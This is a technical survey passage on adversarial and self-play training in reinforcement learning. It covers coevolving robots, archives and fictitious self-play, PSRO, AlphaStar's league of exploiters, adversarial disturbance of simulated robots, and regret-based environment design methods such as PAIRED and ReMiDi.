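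Some prey did find a way to handle both kinds of predator, moving in circles until their sensors detected one and then fleeing at speed. This compromise did not last. Nolfi and Floreano suggest in *How Co-Evolution can Enhance the Adaptive Power of Artificial Evolution* that it was less effective against each kind of predator than the matching specialised strategy. The prey faced the same choice as a learner with an all-round policy B and a specialised policy A. While predators use only one attack, selection favours prey that specialise against it, and the prey lose their defence against the other.

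A learner can therefore forget a skill without any fault in its memory, because training rewards success against current opponents and nothing protects a skill they no longer test. Its win rate can even rise as it forgets, since the missing skill doesn't affect results until an opponent brings back the old attack. According to Simione and Nolfi (2019), abandoning and rediscovering similar strategies has been the most common outcome of competitive coevolution experiments.

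When Nolfi and Floreano gave the prey a better sensor, a camera with a 240-degree view, both sides became better at beating opponents from across the run. They argue that prey with poor sensors soon reached the limit of each strategy and could respond to good predators only by switching strategies, while prey with a camera could keep refining the strategy they had. Varying the surroundings helped less. In five different arenas, some with obstacles, average performance rose only slightly, and only for the first 20 generations.

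Nolfi and Floreano also question whether cycling is always a failure. They argue that if no single strategy works against everything the opponent might do, the best available response is to switch strategies to suit the current opponent. This is right for robots that can follow only one strategy at a time. But the table resembles rock-paper-scissors, in which a player who picks each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent. Each robot's network was a fixed rule for turning sensor readings into wheel speeds, with no built-in way to choose at random between hiding and running. Part of the cycling may therefore be due to the kind of policy the learner could represent.

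### Why both sides can look finished

At a local equilibrium, scores are steady, gradients are close to zero, and small random changes to either side's strategy bring no improvement. These are the usual signs that training is complete, but they only cover strategies close to the current ones, so they miss a distant threat such as attack 2 against policy A.

Nolfi and Floreano froze the best robots from each of their experiments and evolved new opponents from random starting points, so the search was not limited to strategies close to those of the original opponents. In three settings, including the two that had richer sensors or varied arenas, the new opponents always reached optimal or near-optimal performance within 100 generations. They were specialists that could beat one particular champion and others like it. The original pairs were often cycling rather than at rest, so this was not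 strictly a test of local equilibria, but it shows that a champion can have a weakness that its own training partner is not exploiting.

A new adversary can also fail against a beatable champion, as the chess exploiter may have done. In a fourth setting, with light sensors and an arena full of obstacles, new predators failed in eight of ten runs, catching the prey less than 15% of the time. The prey were beatable, since the best co-evolved predators caught the best co-evolved prey at least 25% of the time in nine of ten runs. The new predators caught almost nothing at the start, so they were disengaged from the first generation.

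### The Red Queen effect and matches across time

When two systems train against each other, each side's score depends on the other's current strength, so the score cannot show whether either is improving. A 50% win rate could come from two experts improving at the same pace, two novices cycling through the same strategies, or two systems that have stopped changing. Researchers call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

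Pollack and Blair saw this in their first backgammon run. From about generation 20,000, performance against Pubeval began to falter, even though challengers were beating the champion more and more often. Small changes to a good network mostly produced similar players, and a handful of games was too few to reliably distinguish a better player from a lucky one.

Matches between checkpoints from different times give a more stable reference. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed testing the best individual of each generation against the best opponents of all earlier generations. Nolfi and Floreano extended this to opponents from later generations. The results form a grid, with learners in order of age along one side and adversaries along the other. If both sides improve steadily, the more recent player wins almost every match, so the learner's wins fill one triangle of the grid and the adversary's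 wins fill the other. Cycling breaks the triangles into bands, because players beat some distant generations and lose to others. If the learner forgets, a recent learner loses to an adversary that its ancestors could beat. During disengagement, one side wins a whole block of the grid.

In the original robot experiment, the two halves of the grid did not differ significantly, so being more recent gave a robot no detectable advantage, even after 100 generations of selection for winning. Average performance against opponents from the whole run did not rise either.

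Cartlidge found ambiguities in the plots based on Cliff and Miller's method and recommends using other visualisations alongside them. A more basic limit of the grid is that all the opponents come from one training run. Simione and Nolfi distinguish local progress (against current opponents), historical progress (against earlier ones) and global progress (against new ones). Matches across time can reveal historical progress, but a pair in a mediocre stable state might do well against its ancestors and still lose to an opponent from outside the run.

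Nolfi and Floreano repeated the runs in which the prey had cameras, this time testing robots against opponents drawn from all previous generations. These robots did even better against opponents from their own run than robots evolved in the usual way did against theirs. When robots from the two kinds of run met, however, those evolved in the usual way tended to be stronger. Results varied a lot between runs, so the ranking is uncertain, but the robots with higher scores within their own runs clearly had no general advantage.

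### When self-play converges

None of these failures is inevitable, because some forms of self-play provably approach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The standard argument is about each side's average strategy over the whole run. Suppose the learner averages a score of $\bar u$ per round, and neither side could have gained more than $\varepsilon$ per round by playing one fixed strategy throughout. Then no learner strategy scores more than $\bar u + \varepsilon$ against the adversary's average strategy, so the value of the game is at most $\bar u + \varepsilon$. Likewise, no adversary can push the score of the learner's average strategy below $\bar u - \varepsilon$. The exploitability of that average strategy is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$.

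Several algorithms drive $\varepsilon$ towards zero. The best known in poker research is counterfactual regret minimisation, which tracks how much better the other actions would have done at each decision. The guarantee that $\varepsilon$ approaches zero applies to the average of the strategies played during training, and the latest strategy may still be cycling. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player that plays each choice equally often has an optimal average strategy, but loses every round to an opponent who knows which choice comes next.

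The table shows how much the procedure matters in the $xy$ game. It gives the distance from equilibrium after 100 steps of size 0.1, starting from a distance of 1.

| Procedure | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | 1.64 |
| Taking turns | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Simultaneous steps, average of all positions | 0.26 |
| Simultaneous steps with regularisation | 0.61 |
| Optimistic steps | 0.61 |

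Averaging works here because positions on opposite sides of the circle largely cancel out. With a fixed step size, it eventually fails because the spiral keeps growing. After 1,000 steps the average is about 1.45 from the equilibrium, so longer runs need smaller steps. Regularisation adds a penalty for extreme strategies. Here it changes the game to $xy + 0.05x^2 - 0.05y^2$, which turns the outward spiral into an inward one. But a penalty can also move the equilibrium. If it pulled $x$ towards 1 instead of 0, the players would settle near $(0.01, 0.10)$. Optimistic steps use twice the current slope minus the previous one, which partly anticipates where the opponent is heading.

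These methods become harder to use as games grow. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) compared several of them on rock-paper-scissors and larger games of the same type, measuring distance from equilibrium by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match. With three strategies, the optimistic method reduced the divergence from about 0.075 to 0.000005, while a standard evolutionary method ended slightly further from equilibrium than it began. With 100 or 1,000 strategies, the optimistic method made no measurable progress, even though the number of evaluations allowed rose from 32,000 to 20 million for the largest game. The result depends on the settings, but it shows that a method can converge in theory and still make almost no progress in practice. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* also notes that the guarantees for counterfactual regret minimisation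 do not carry over directly to games in which the players' interests partly coincide.

Neural networks weaken the guarantees further. The averaging argument applies to strategies, and averaging two networks' weights does not average their behaviour. If one network steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, a network with their average weights might drive straight into it. Averaging the strategies themselves requires either keeping many old networks and choosing one at random for each game, or training another network to imitate the mixture, which introduces errors.

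The argument also assumes that training compares each side's play with every possible strategy, but training a network by small steps compares its play only with nearby ones. At the local equilibrium of policy A and attack 1, for example, neither side changes, and the learner's average strategy is the exploitable policy A. Regularisation doesn't fix this, because a penalty that stops two networks from circling a good equilibrium can also hold them at a bad one.

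## Adding outside opponents: archives, exploiters and populations

Averaging strategies or penalising extreme ones changes how a learner and its adversary adjust to each other, but it doesn't introduce an attack that both have missed. Researchers can introduce one by adding an outside opponent, such as an old version of the adversary, a specialist trained to beat the learner, or a strategy copied from human players. This changes the learner's training objective. Once attack 2 makes up more than a quarter of the contests, policy B scores higher on average than policy A, and a learner that can compare the two will switch to B.

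For this to work, something has to find attack 2, attack 2 has to make up a large enough share of the training, and the learner has to be able to get from A to B. If every small change to A makes it worse against both attacks, as in the earlier local equilibrium, a learner limited to small steps will stay at A under any mix of the two and lose more often. Archives, exploiters and populations mostly help find attacks and give them enough weight.

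### Archives of past opponents

The easiest outside opponents to obtain are those saved from earlier in the same run. In the 1990s, Rosin and Belew proposed a "hall of fame" for coevolution. It keeps the best individual from each generation and tests new candidates against a sample of these past winners as well as against current opponents. A learner therefore loses points if it forgets how to beat an old strategy.

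Fictitious self-play applies the same idea to a single learner, which trains against a uniform mixture of all its past policies. In rock-paper-scissors, this slows the cycle. If the history contains only rock and paper, scissors becomes the best reply once paper makes up more than two thirds of it. As the history grows, each new move changes the mixture less. In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture converges to an equilibrium if the learner finds a good enough best response each time.

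A uniform mixture also gives a rare but dangerous opponent very little weight, and it spends many games on opponents that the learner always beats. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced prioritised fictitious self-play to deal with both problems. The learner $L$ meets a frozen opponent $B$ from the archive $\mathcal{C}$ with probability

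$$\frac{f(\Pr[L \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}} f(\Pr[L \text{ beats } C])}$$

The default weighting, $f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p$, gives no games to opponents the learner always beats, and a larger exponent $p$ concentrates training on the hardest opponents. The alternative, $f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1-x)$, favours opponents near the learner's own level.

Suppose the archive holds nine opponents that use attack 1 and one that uses attack 2, and treat the scores of A and B as win rates. The weightings give these results for a learner that currently plays A.

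| Sampling rule | Share of games against attack 2 | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| $f_{\text{hard}}$, $p = 1$ | 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| $f_{\text{hard}}$, $p = 2$ | 90% | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| $f_{\text{var}}$ | 10% | 0.82 | 0.70 |

A scores higher than B against the uniform archive, even though the archive includes attack 2, which exposes A's weakness. Prioritising hard opponents makes B score higher, but only temporarily. Once the learner plays B, it wins 70% of its games against every opponent, so all opponents are weighted equally, the share of attack 2 falls back to 10%, and A scores higher again. A learner that mixes the two policies settles where attack 2 makes up a quarter of its games. With $p = 1$, it plays A half the time and its worst-case win rate is 40%. With $p = 2$, it plays A about 23% of the time and its worst-case win rate is 56%.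 Larger exponents bring the worst case closer to B's 70%, which fits Vinyals and colleagues' description of $f_{\text{hard}}$ as a smooth approximation of the max-min objective.

No weighting can help if the run never produced attack 2. This may be why Nolfi and Floreano's robots gained no general advantage from training against all previous generations.

### Policy-space response oracles

Researchers can also expand an archive by training new opponents for it. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a general method for doing this, called policy-space response oracles (PSRO).

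1. Give each player a single random policy, and record the players' average scores in a payoff table.
2. From the table, work out a probability for each policy in each player's set. This mixture is the player's meta-strategy.
3. For each player, freeze the opponents and train a new policy against them by reinforcement learning, drawing the opponents' policies from their meta-strategies in every episode.
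4. Add the new policies to the sets, run games to fill in the missing table entries, and go back to step 2.

If step 2 computes an equilibrium of the table and step 3 finds exact best responses, this is an older algorithm called double oracle. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with rock. Each adds paper, and the equilibrium of the game with only rock and paper is to play paper. Each then adds scissors. The table now covers the whole game, its equilibrium is to play each move with equal probability, and no new policy can improve on it. The same sequence of best responses cycled when each player replaced its old strategy, but here it ends at the equilibrium because the players keep their old strategies. However, they had to list every strategy in the game, which is impossible in a large one. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that many games need far fewer strategies than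 they contain.

Putting all the probability on the newest frozen policy in step 2 gives iterated best response, which can cycle, while spreading it evenly gives fictitious play. Lanctot and colleagues worried that a learner trained only against an equilibrium mixture would never practise in situations that equilibrium players avoid, so they gave every policy in the set a minimum probability.

They also measured how closely ordinary training fits a learner to its partner. They trained pairs of agents together several times, changing only the random seed, and then swapped partners between runs. In their laser-tag game, two players with a limited view moved around a maze, and a player scored a point for hitting the other twice with a beam. On one small map, the players' combined score averaged 30.4 with their original partners and 20.0 with partners from another run, a loss of 34%. On a map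 where players could see less, the loss was 72%. There was almost no loss in two other games, where players collected apples or walked to a destination and had little need to respond to each other.

A parallel version of PSRO, which trains a fixed number of levels at once with each level responding to those below it, reduced the losses on those two maps to 5.5% and 15%. Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. On the harder map, the loss was 25% with three levels, 16% with five and 15% with ten. On each map, the agents did about 7% worse with their own partners than ordinary agents did, but much better with strangers.

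These figures show dependence on a familiar partner, which is related to exploitability but distinct from it. The score is the sum of both players' points, so a fall means fewer tags overall, not that one side found a winning attack. Leduc poker gives a more direct test of exploitability, with mixed results. PSRO and its parallel version reduced exploitability faster at first than a neural-network form of fictitious self-play, but they levelled off and ended up more exploitable. The PSRO agents won more against fixed, weaker opponents. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that fictitious self-play learned a more accurate average strategy deep in the game, while PSRO mixes only once, by choosing a whole policy at the start.

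### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar is a DeepMind program for StarCraft II, a real-time game in which each player gathers resources, builds an army and sees only part of the map. The game has clear local optima. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. It does worse if it builds air units before learning to use them, and random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct decisions needed to use them well.

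Their answer was a league of agents that all started as imitators of human players. Every agent received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The main agents, the ones intended for use, sometimes earned extra reward for following a strategy sampled from human games. The exploiters needed no special reward, because the choice of opponents determined what they learned to attack.

| | Trains against | Joins the archive | Restarts from the human imitator |
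|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Self-play (35%), all past players (50%), and past players and exploiters that beat it (15%) | At regular intervals | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, with easier past versions if it rarely wins | After beating all main agents in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | Every time it joins |
| League exploiter | All past players | After beating all players in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | With 25% probability when it joins |

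A main exploiter looks for weaknesses in the current main agents, and a league exploiter looks for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. Restarting an exploiter matters because it might otherwise find only variations of its last attack. Frozen copies of exploiters stay in the archive, so a main agent that loses to one keeps playing against it until it learns to win.

*An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023), which applies both league training and PSRO to simulated football, explains that a main agent in a league aims to beat everyone in the population, while PSRO trains against a subset selected using game theory.

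Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in a simplified setting with one map and one match-up. The first measure is a rating on an Elo-type scale, where a 284-point gap predicts that the stronger player wins about three games in four. The second compares two leagues when each uses its best mixture of players against the other, so a higher figure means the league is harder to exploit.

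| League | Main agents' rating | League against league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Another comparison, using only main agents, measured forgetting. The forgetting column gives an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Choice of opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
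|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
| Prioritised fictitious self-play | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half prioritised, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |

With self-play alone, the agent learned quickly but forgot old skills. Training against a uniform archive preserved those skills but limited its rating. Mixing the two avoided both problems, and adding exploiters then brought a larger improvement than adding the archive had.

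The full league trained for 44 days, and its main agents reached ratings above 99.8% of ranked human players. The main agents also showed signs of growing more robust. Main exploiters became less successful over time, and the main agents beat more and more of the 17 held-out agents that the researchers had trained to follow particular strategies, such as an early attack with flying units.

This is good evidence that exploiters improved the main agents, but weaker evidence that the final agents were hard to exploit. The opponents used for the ratings included 20 early league exploiters from a full league run, so a learner that had trained with league exploiters may have already faced similar strategies. Main exploiters' success could also have fallen because each one restarted from a human imitator and had limited time to catch up with ever stronger main agents. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge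 that their anonymous games against people did not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play. A direct test would be to freeze a final main agent and train new adversaries against it without the league's time limit.

Human data also contributed more than the league's composition. Agents trained without it in the simplified setting were rated 149, compared with 1,540 for agents that started from human play, stayed close to it and practised human strategies. Even an agent trained only to imitate human play was rated 936. Many of the league's useful attacks may therefore have been variations on what people had already discovered, and a league that started from random play might have found far fewer.

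### Training new adversaries against the result

Two studies tested populations more directly by attacking the finished learner. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky and colleagues, 2020) studied simulated robots with adversaries that disturb their movement. A controller trained with one adversary remained highly exploitable by new ones. Training with several randomly initialised adversaries, and picking one at random each time, produced more robust controllers.

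In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022), Czempin and Gleave measured how much training a new attacker needed to beat the learner. In two simple games, attackers needed more training to exploit learners that had trained with a population, and larger populations gave more protection. This is robustness in the graded sense that Timbers and colleagues suggested, since attacks became harder but not impossible. We can't infer from two simple games how much more training an attacker would need in a game like StarCraft.

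### A wind farm where the archive did worse

A wind-farm experiment suggests that a larger collection of opponents doesn't always help. Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, simulated two turbines, one behind the other. A controller can increase total power by turning the front turbine slightly away from the wind, which steers that turbine's wake past the rear one. The adversary tried to make the controller steer badly by altering, within fixed limits, the readings for wind speed, wind direction, turbine angle and power.

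The experiment compared three ways of training the two sides.

- In the "arms race", each controller trained only against the latest adversary, and each adversary only against the latest controller.
- In the archive version, each controller trained against all earlier adversaries and ordinary random noise, with equal probability.
- In simultaneous self-play, both sides trained together throughout.

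Quick and colleagues then took the best controller and the strongest adversary from each method, added a controller trained only on random noise, and tested them against each other. At worst, the arms-race controller produced about 8% more power than a farm that doesn't steer. Other controllers had worst-case losses of 32% and, for the one trained on random noise, 39%. Under attack, the noise-trained controller commanded angles so extreme that they would probably have broken a real turbine.

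On this evidence, training against the latest adversary alone can sometimes produce a more robust learner than training against an archive. Uniform sampling from the archive may have contributed, because each adversary's share of the training shrinks as the archive grows. After nine rounds, each gets about a tenth, which is why Policy A survived in the ten-opponent archive. Quick and colleagues did not test prioritised sampling, which might have done better.

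The arms race also produced the forgetting that archives are meant to prevent. The round 6 controller could no longer handle random noise, and the round 9 controller could no longer handle accurate sensors. The archive controllers did better in both conditions in nearly every round. The winner therefore came from a good round in an unstable run, and stopping at a different round could have produced a much worse controller. Within the run, adversaries consistently dominated the controllers they were paired with, so the 8% gain is a worst case only over the few adversaries in the final comparison.

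The sample is also small, with two turbines, five wind conditions and no turbulence. Quick and colleagues warn that different random seeds would almost certainly give different results, so the ranking of the three methods could easily change. The advantage over training on random noise is more believable, because the adversary found coordinated errors that random noise would rarely produce. One of the controllers also had protection that did not depend on training. It calculated its angles from a wake model and was designed so that false readings could never reduce power below that of a farm that doesn't steer.

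### Larger jumps between strategies

All these methods change the opponents, but the learner still improves by small steps, so a learner stuck at A may need a different way to search. In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025), a large language model writes each policy as a program. A single edit to the code can replace a rule such as "move in a circle" with one that predicts the opponent's path, while a neural network might have to pass through many worse policies to make the same change.

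In the simplest version, the model sees one program for each side and the result of their contest, and tries to write a better program. The second version keeps an archive of programs, and a new program only has to differ from those already in it. The third, quality-diversity self-play, also adds new kinds of program to the archive, but a program that resembles an existing one must beat it to replace it. As a control, the researchers gave the model its previous program without any score.

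The test for all four methods was a chase in which the pursuer is faster but turns slowly, and the evader is slower but can turn freely. Each method produced 250 programs per side, including tree search, path prediction and simple rules of thumb. Quality-diversity self-play was the only method whose best programs were strong on both sides, and they matched or beat the human-written ones. But the differences between methods were not statistically significant. The simplest version, which has no archive, produced the highest-rated evader, and even the control produced strong pursuers.

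Dharna and colleagues suspect that the model already knew good solutions from textbooks and public code. If so, the chase shows that a language model can jump between strategies, but not that competition helped it do so. Feedback mattered more in a second task, a password-guessing game, where the control beat none of the three hardest defences and the other methods beat two. In the chase, the best programs played only against each other and the human-written ones. Nobody searched for a new program that could beat the best ones, so the tournament doesn't establish that they were robust.

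Digital Red Queen (2026) combines programs written by a language model with an archive. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) describes how it evolves short assembly programs that compete to survive in a simulated computer's memory, with each new program facing all earlier winners. Within each round, the method sorts candidates by behaviour and keeps the best of each kind, so that one early success doesn't crowd out the alternatives. The archive guards against cycling and the language model can make large changes, so the method addresses both sides of a local equilibrium.

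As an archive grows, training needs a rule for choosing which opponents to play. Anne and colleagues compared several rules on Pong, a cat-and-mouse game and a pursuit game. The original rule picked opponents that had behaved differently, but an opponent's behaviour depends on whom it faced, and a high score may only mean that it faced someone weak. One of the new rules plays all candidates against the same set of earlier opponents, then chooses candidates that differ in which of those opponents they do well or badly against. Choosing opponents from tournament results in this way led to stronger and more varied strategies than choosing by behaviour, but it required extra games that mostly served no other purpose.

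The choice of training opponent can also depend on the environment. An opponent that is easy on one race track may be hard on another, so one method in Samvelyan's thesis keeps a separate store of difficult environments for each opponent.

### What outside opponents cost

AlphaStar's league trained 12 agents at once, each using 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days, or nearly 17,000 chip-days in total. Nine of the 12 were exploiters, so about three quarters of the computing went into agents that nobody intended to use as the final player. *TStarBot-X* (2020) tried the same approach with one main agent and four exploiters, but could generate data at only 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learn from it at 1/30. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) tries to reduce the computing needed by making exploiters learn from less data, which is sensible because the league keeps retraining them.

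Another drawback of PSRO is the size of its payoff table. With $n$ players and $K$ policies each, the table has $K^n$ entries, so 100 policies per player mean 10,000 match-ups for two players and a million for three. The parallel version avoids the table by estimating meta-strategies during training, but it uses slightly outdated copies of the other policies. Training each new policy from scratch also means relearning basic skills, while starting from an existing policy risks staying near the same local optimum.

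Favouring hard opponents avoids wasting training on easy games, but a learner that loses every game also learns little, as the chess exploiter's failure suggested. Vinyals and colleagues therefore switched struggling main agents to opponents near their own level. Exploiters that won fewer than 20% of their games against the main agents could practise against older versions of those agents first.

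Exploiters are learners too, so they can also get stuck in local optima. Many of AlphaStar's were narrow specialists. Among the league's players of one race, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. An exploiter doesn't need to be robust to be useful, because a single good attack is enough to expose a weakness. But if several exploiters start from the same agent trained to imitate humans and settle on similar attacks, the main agent can learn to beat all of them and still have a weakness none of them found.

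## Adversaries that set or disturb the learner's tasks

Most of the opponents described so far play the same game as the learner. An adversary can also change the learner's task, for example by pushing a robot while it walks or by building a maze for it to cross. This extends adversarial training to problems with no natural opponent, but the adversary can win by setting impossible tasks.

### Pushing a simulated robot

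A controller that learns in simulation often fails on a real robot, because the simulator's masses and friction are never quite right. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues treated these errors as extra forces. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, acts like a force at the contact points that opposes the robot's motion. They reasoned that a controller able to withstand any disturbing force up to some limit should also cope with a body or a floor that differs from the simulated one.

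Their method lets an adversary apply forces at chosen points on the robot, such as the feet of a two-legged walker. The adversary's reward is the negative of the learner's reward. Both start from random policies, and training alternates between them.

1. Freeze the adversary, and train the learner against it for a set number of updates.
2. Freeze the learner, and train the adversary against it for a set number of updates.
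3. Go back to step 1, and continue until training converges.

Some of the disturbances the adversary found were subtle. When a cart was moving fast with a pole balanced upright on it, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to keep the pole from falling. A push the other way would have done less harm, since the cart could have slowed down.

Pinto and colleagues compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning on five simulated tasks, using 50 random starts per task. They then changed the mass of the robot's body, the friction, or both. Controllers trained with an adversary performed better in most of these conditions, while the ordinary controllers earned much less reward when the friction differed from its value in training.

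Training with an adversary also helped when nothing disturbed the robot. The best two-legged walker scored 5,854, compared with 5,418 with ordinary training. On the swimming and hopping tasks, the best controller was slightly worse with an adversary (354 versus 358, and 3,590 versus 3,614), but the average over all 50 starts was better. The gain must have come from the weaker runs, which suggests fewer of them got stuck in poor solutions.

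Changes in mass and friction are a fair held-out test, because the adversary could only imitate them indirectly. Pinto and colleagues also froze the finished controllers and trained new adversaries against them. The adversarially trained controllers again did better, but Pinto and colleagues attribute this to those controllers having met similar adversaries in training. Other adversaries can be more damaging. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* gives the example of a robot that learns to cancel one adversary's wind. Another adversary can then exploit it by blowing from a different direction, and if the wind stops, the robot may keep leaning and become unstable.

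The limit on the adversary's force largely determines how hard the training is. If the limit is zero, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the learner from completing the task. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) cites later studies in which the adversary converged faster than the learner, which led to overly aggressive disturbances and made training unstable.

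This is compatible with Jin and colleagues' result that a fast adversary makes the learner's resting points more meaningful. Their result concerns where training can settle, and a learner that fails whatever it does has no useful gradient to follow towards such a point. *Taming the Adversary* proposes regulating the adversary through its objective instead of restricting its actions. The objective is the ratio of the cost the adversary causes to the disturbance it applies. In the paper's experiments, this improved robustness to forces and to wrong masses, most clearly for a double pendulum.

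### When the setter is purely hostile

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained a one-legged hopping robot against an adversary without such restraint. The adversary could twist each of the robot's joints. Over the first 300 rounds of training, they raised its maximum strength from 10% of the learner's to 100%. The learner's reward then fell to zero and stayed there for the remaining rounds.

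A better training method would not solve this problem, because it comes from the max-min objective itself. Suppose the adversary from the first example gains a third attack that reduces every policy's score to 0. Policies A and B now both have a worst case of 0, so the objective no longer ranks B above A. A setter that builds mazes can cause the same problem by walling off the goal in a single maze, because every policy then has the same worst case.

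Random tasks, the obvious alternative, are often solvable but rarely contain much structure. If obstacles are placed at random, long winding corridors almost never appear, so a learner gets little practice at navigating mazes. Dennis and colleagues wanted a setter that would produce structured tasks that could still be solved.

### Rewarding the setter for regret

Their solution was to reward the setter for the learner's regret, the gap between the best achievable score on a task and the learner's score. An impossible task gives zero regret because the best achievable score is as low as the learner's. The best achievable score is usually unknown, so their method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent, the antagonist, which attempts the same task. The setter and the antagonist both earn the antagonist's score minus the learner's, and the learner earns the negative of that difference.

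Suppose the setter can choose among three tasks.

| Task | Learner's score | Antagonist's score | Reward for a hostile setter | Reward for a regret-based setter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |

The hostile setter picks task 1, which may well be impossible, while the regret-based setter picks task 2, where the antagonist has shown that a better score is possible.

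Regret can also order tasks from easy to hard. Suppose faster solutions earn more, so the antagonist scores 0.9 on a short maze and 0.6 on a long one, and the learner fails both. The short maze has the higher regret, so the setter chooses it first. Once the learner matches the antagonist there, regret on that maze falls to zero and the setter switches to the long one. The setter therefore tends to choose the easiest task that the learner still fails and the antagonist can solve.

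Dennis and colleagues tested this on mazes where the learner sees only a small area in front of it. The setter placed the learner, the goal and then the obstacles one at a time. With PAIRED, the mazes became more complex during training, and the learner solved longer and longer ones. With a hostile setter, the learner did no better than with random mazes. Using a population of hostile setters and learners didn't help either, because the setters' reward still favoured impossible tasks.

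They then tried the finished learners on mazes designed by people, with ten attempts from each of five training runs.

| Training | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random tasks | 0% | 0% |
| Hostile setter | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

All the methods did well on some simpler layouts, so PAIRED's advantage appeared mainly where the route was long. The PAIRED learners still failed most of their attempts at both hard mazes, and the exact percentages are uncertain because there were only five runs. The test mazes were new to the learners, but nobody chose them to exploit a particular learner's weaknesses. The results are therefore better evidence that the skill transfers to new mazes than that it would remain effective against a setter newly trained to make the learner fail.

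The theoretical guarantee depends on the antagonist. If training reaches an equilibrium in which the setter and antagonist together make the best possible reply to the learner, the learner's policy has the lowest possible worst-case regret. If the setter and antagonist each make only their own best reply, the learner is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the antagonist on every task, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist is weak. For example, the learner and antagonist might both score 0 on a maze that is difficult but solvable. The estimated regret is then zero, as it would be for an impossible maze, so the setter has no reason to choose it. Training can therefore miss a weakness that the two share, as it can when several exploiters settle on the same attack.

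### Regret that no training can remove

Training can stall even when regret is measured perfectly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the learner can't tell which maze it is in. Reaching the goal earns 1, and choosing the wrong side earns −1.

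A learner that always goes left has no regret in the first maze and a regret of 2 in the second. If it picks a side at random, it averages 0 in each maze. The correct side scores 1, so the learner's regret is 1 in both. No policy can get its worst-case regret below 1. The setter can also choose ordinary mazes, which give a reward of at most 0.9 for reaching the goal and nothing for failing, so a learner that fails all of them has a regret of at most 0.9 on each.

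The setter maximizes regret by choosing each of the two T-mazes half the time, although the learner has nothing left to learn from them. A learner that solves all the ordinary mazes does no better on the regret objective than one that solves none, because both have a worst-case regret of 1. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. Unlike a local equilibrium, it doesn't depend on either side being limited to small changes, because the setter couldn't increase regret with any other choice of tasks and the learner couldn't reduce its worst-case regret with any other policy.

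Their repair, ReMiDi, trains in stages. The first stage uses an ordinary regret-based setter. In the second, the setter cannot use tasks that look the same to the learner as those from the first stage, and the learner keeps its behaviour in any situation that could have arisen in those earlier tasks. Further stages repeat this with the tasks that remain. In theory, each stage lowers or maintains the worst-case regret on the remaining tasks, and the original guarantee still holds.

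One experiment used 64 levers, only one of which was correct. The setter decided whether the learner could see which one it was. When the answer was visible, a correct choice earned 1 and a wrong one −1. When it was hidden, both figures were ten times as large. Random guessing on a hidden answer averages

$$\frac{10 - 63 \times 10}{64} \approx -9.7$$

so its regret is about 19.7. With a visible answer, the regret can't exceed 2 even if the learner is always wrong. The regret-based setter therefore trained the learner almost entirely on hidden answers. Both methods ended up guessing on those, as they should, and were right about one time in 64. When the answer was visible, the learner trained with ReMiDi chose correctly every time, while the other one did little better than guess.

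In another test, simulated robots had to either walk under disturbances or guess an arbitrary action. Ordinary regret-based training concentrated on the guessing tasks. For walking without disturbances, ReMiDi raised the average score from −50 to 257 for a four-legged robot and from 126 to 344 for a two-legged walker. Gains for two other robots were also large compared with the variation across ten runs.

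These experiments used exact regret, so estimation errors can't explain the stall. But Beukman and colleagues designed the experiments to contain regret that no training could remove, and they acknowledge that such regret had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. ReMiDi also requires checking whether a sequence of observations could have come from an earlier task. They could compute this in their test environments, but it may be impractical elsewhere.

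### Estimates that favour solved tasks

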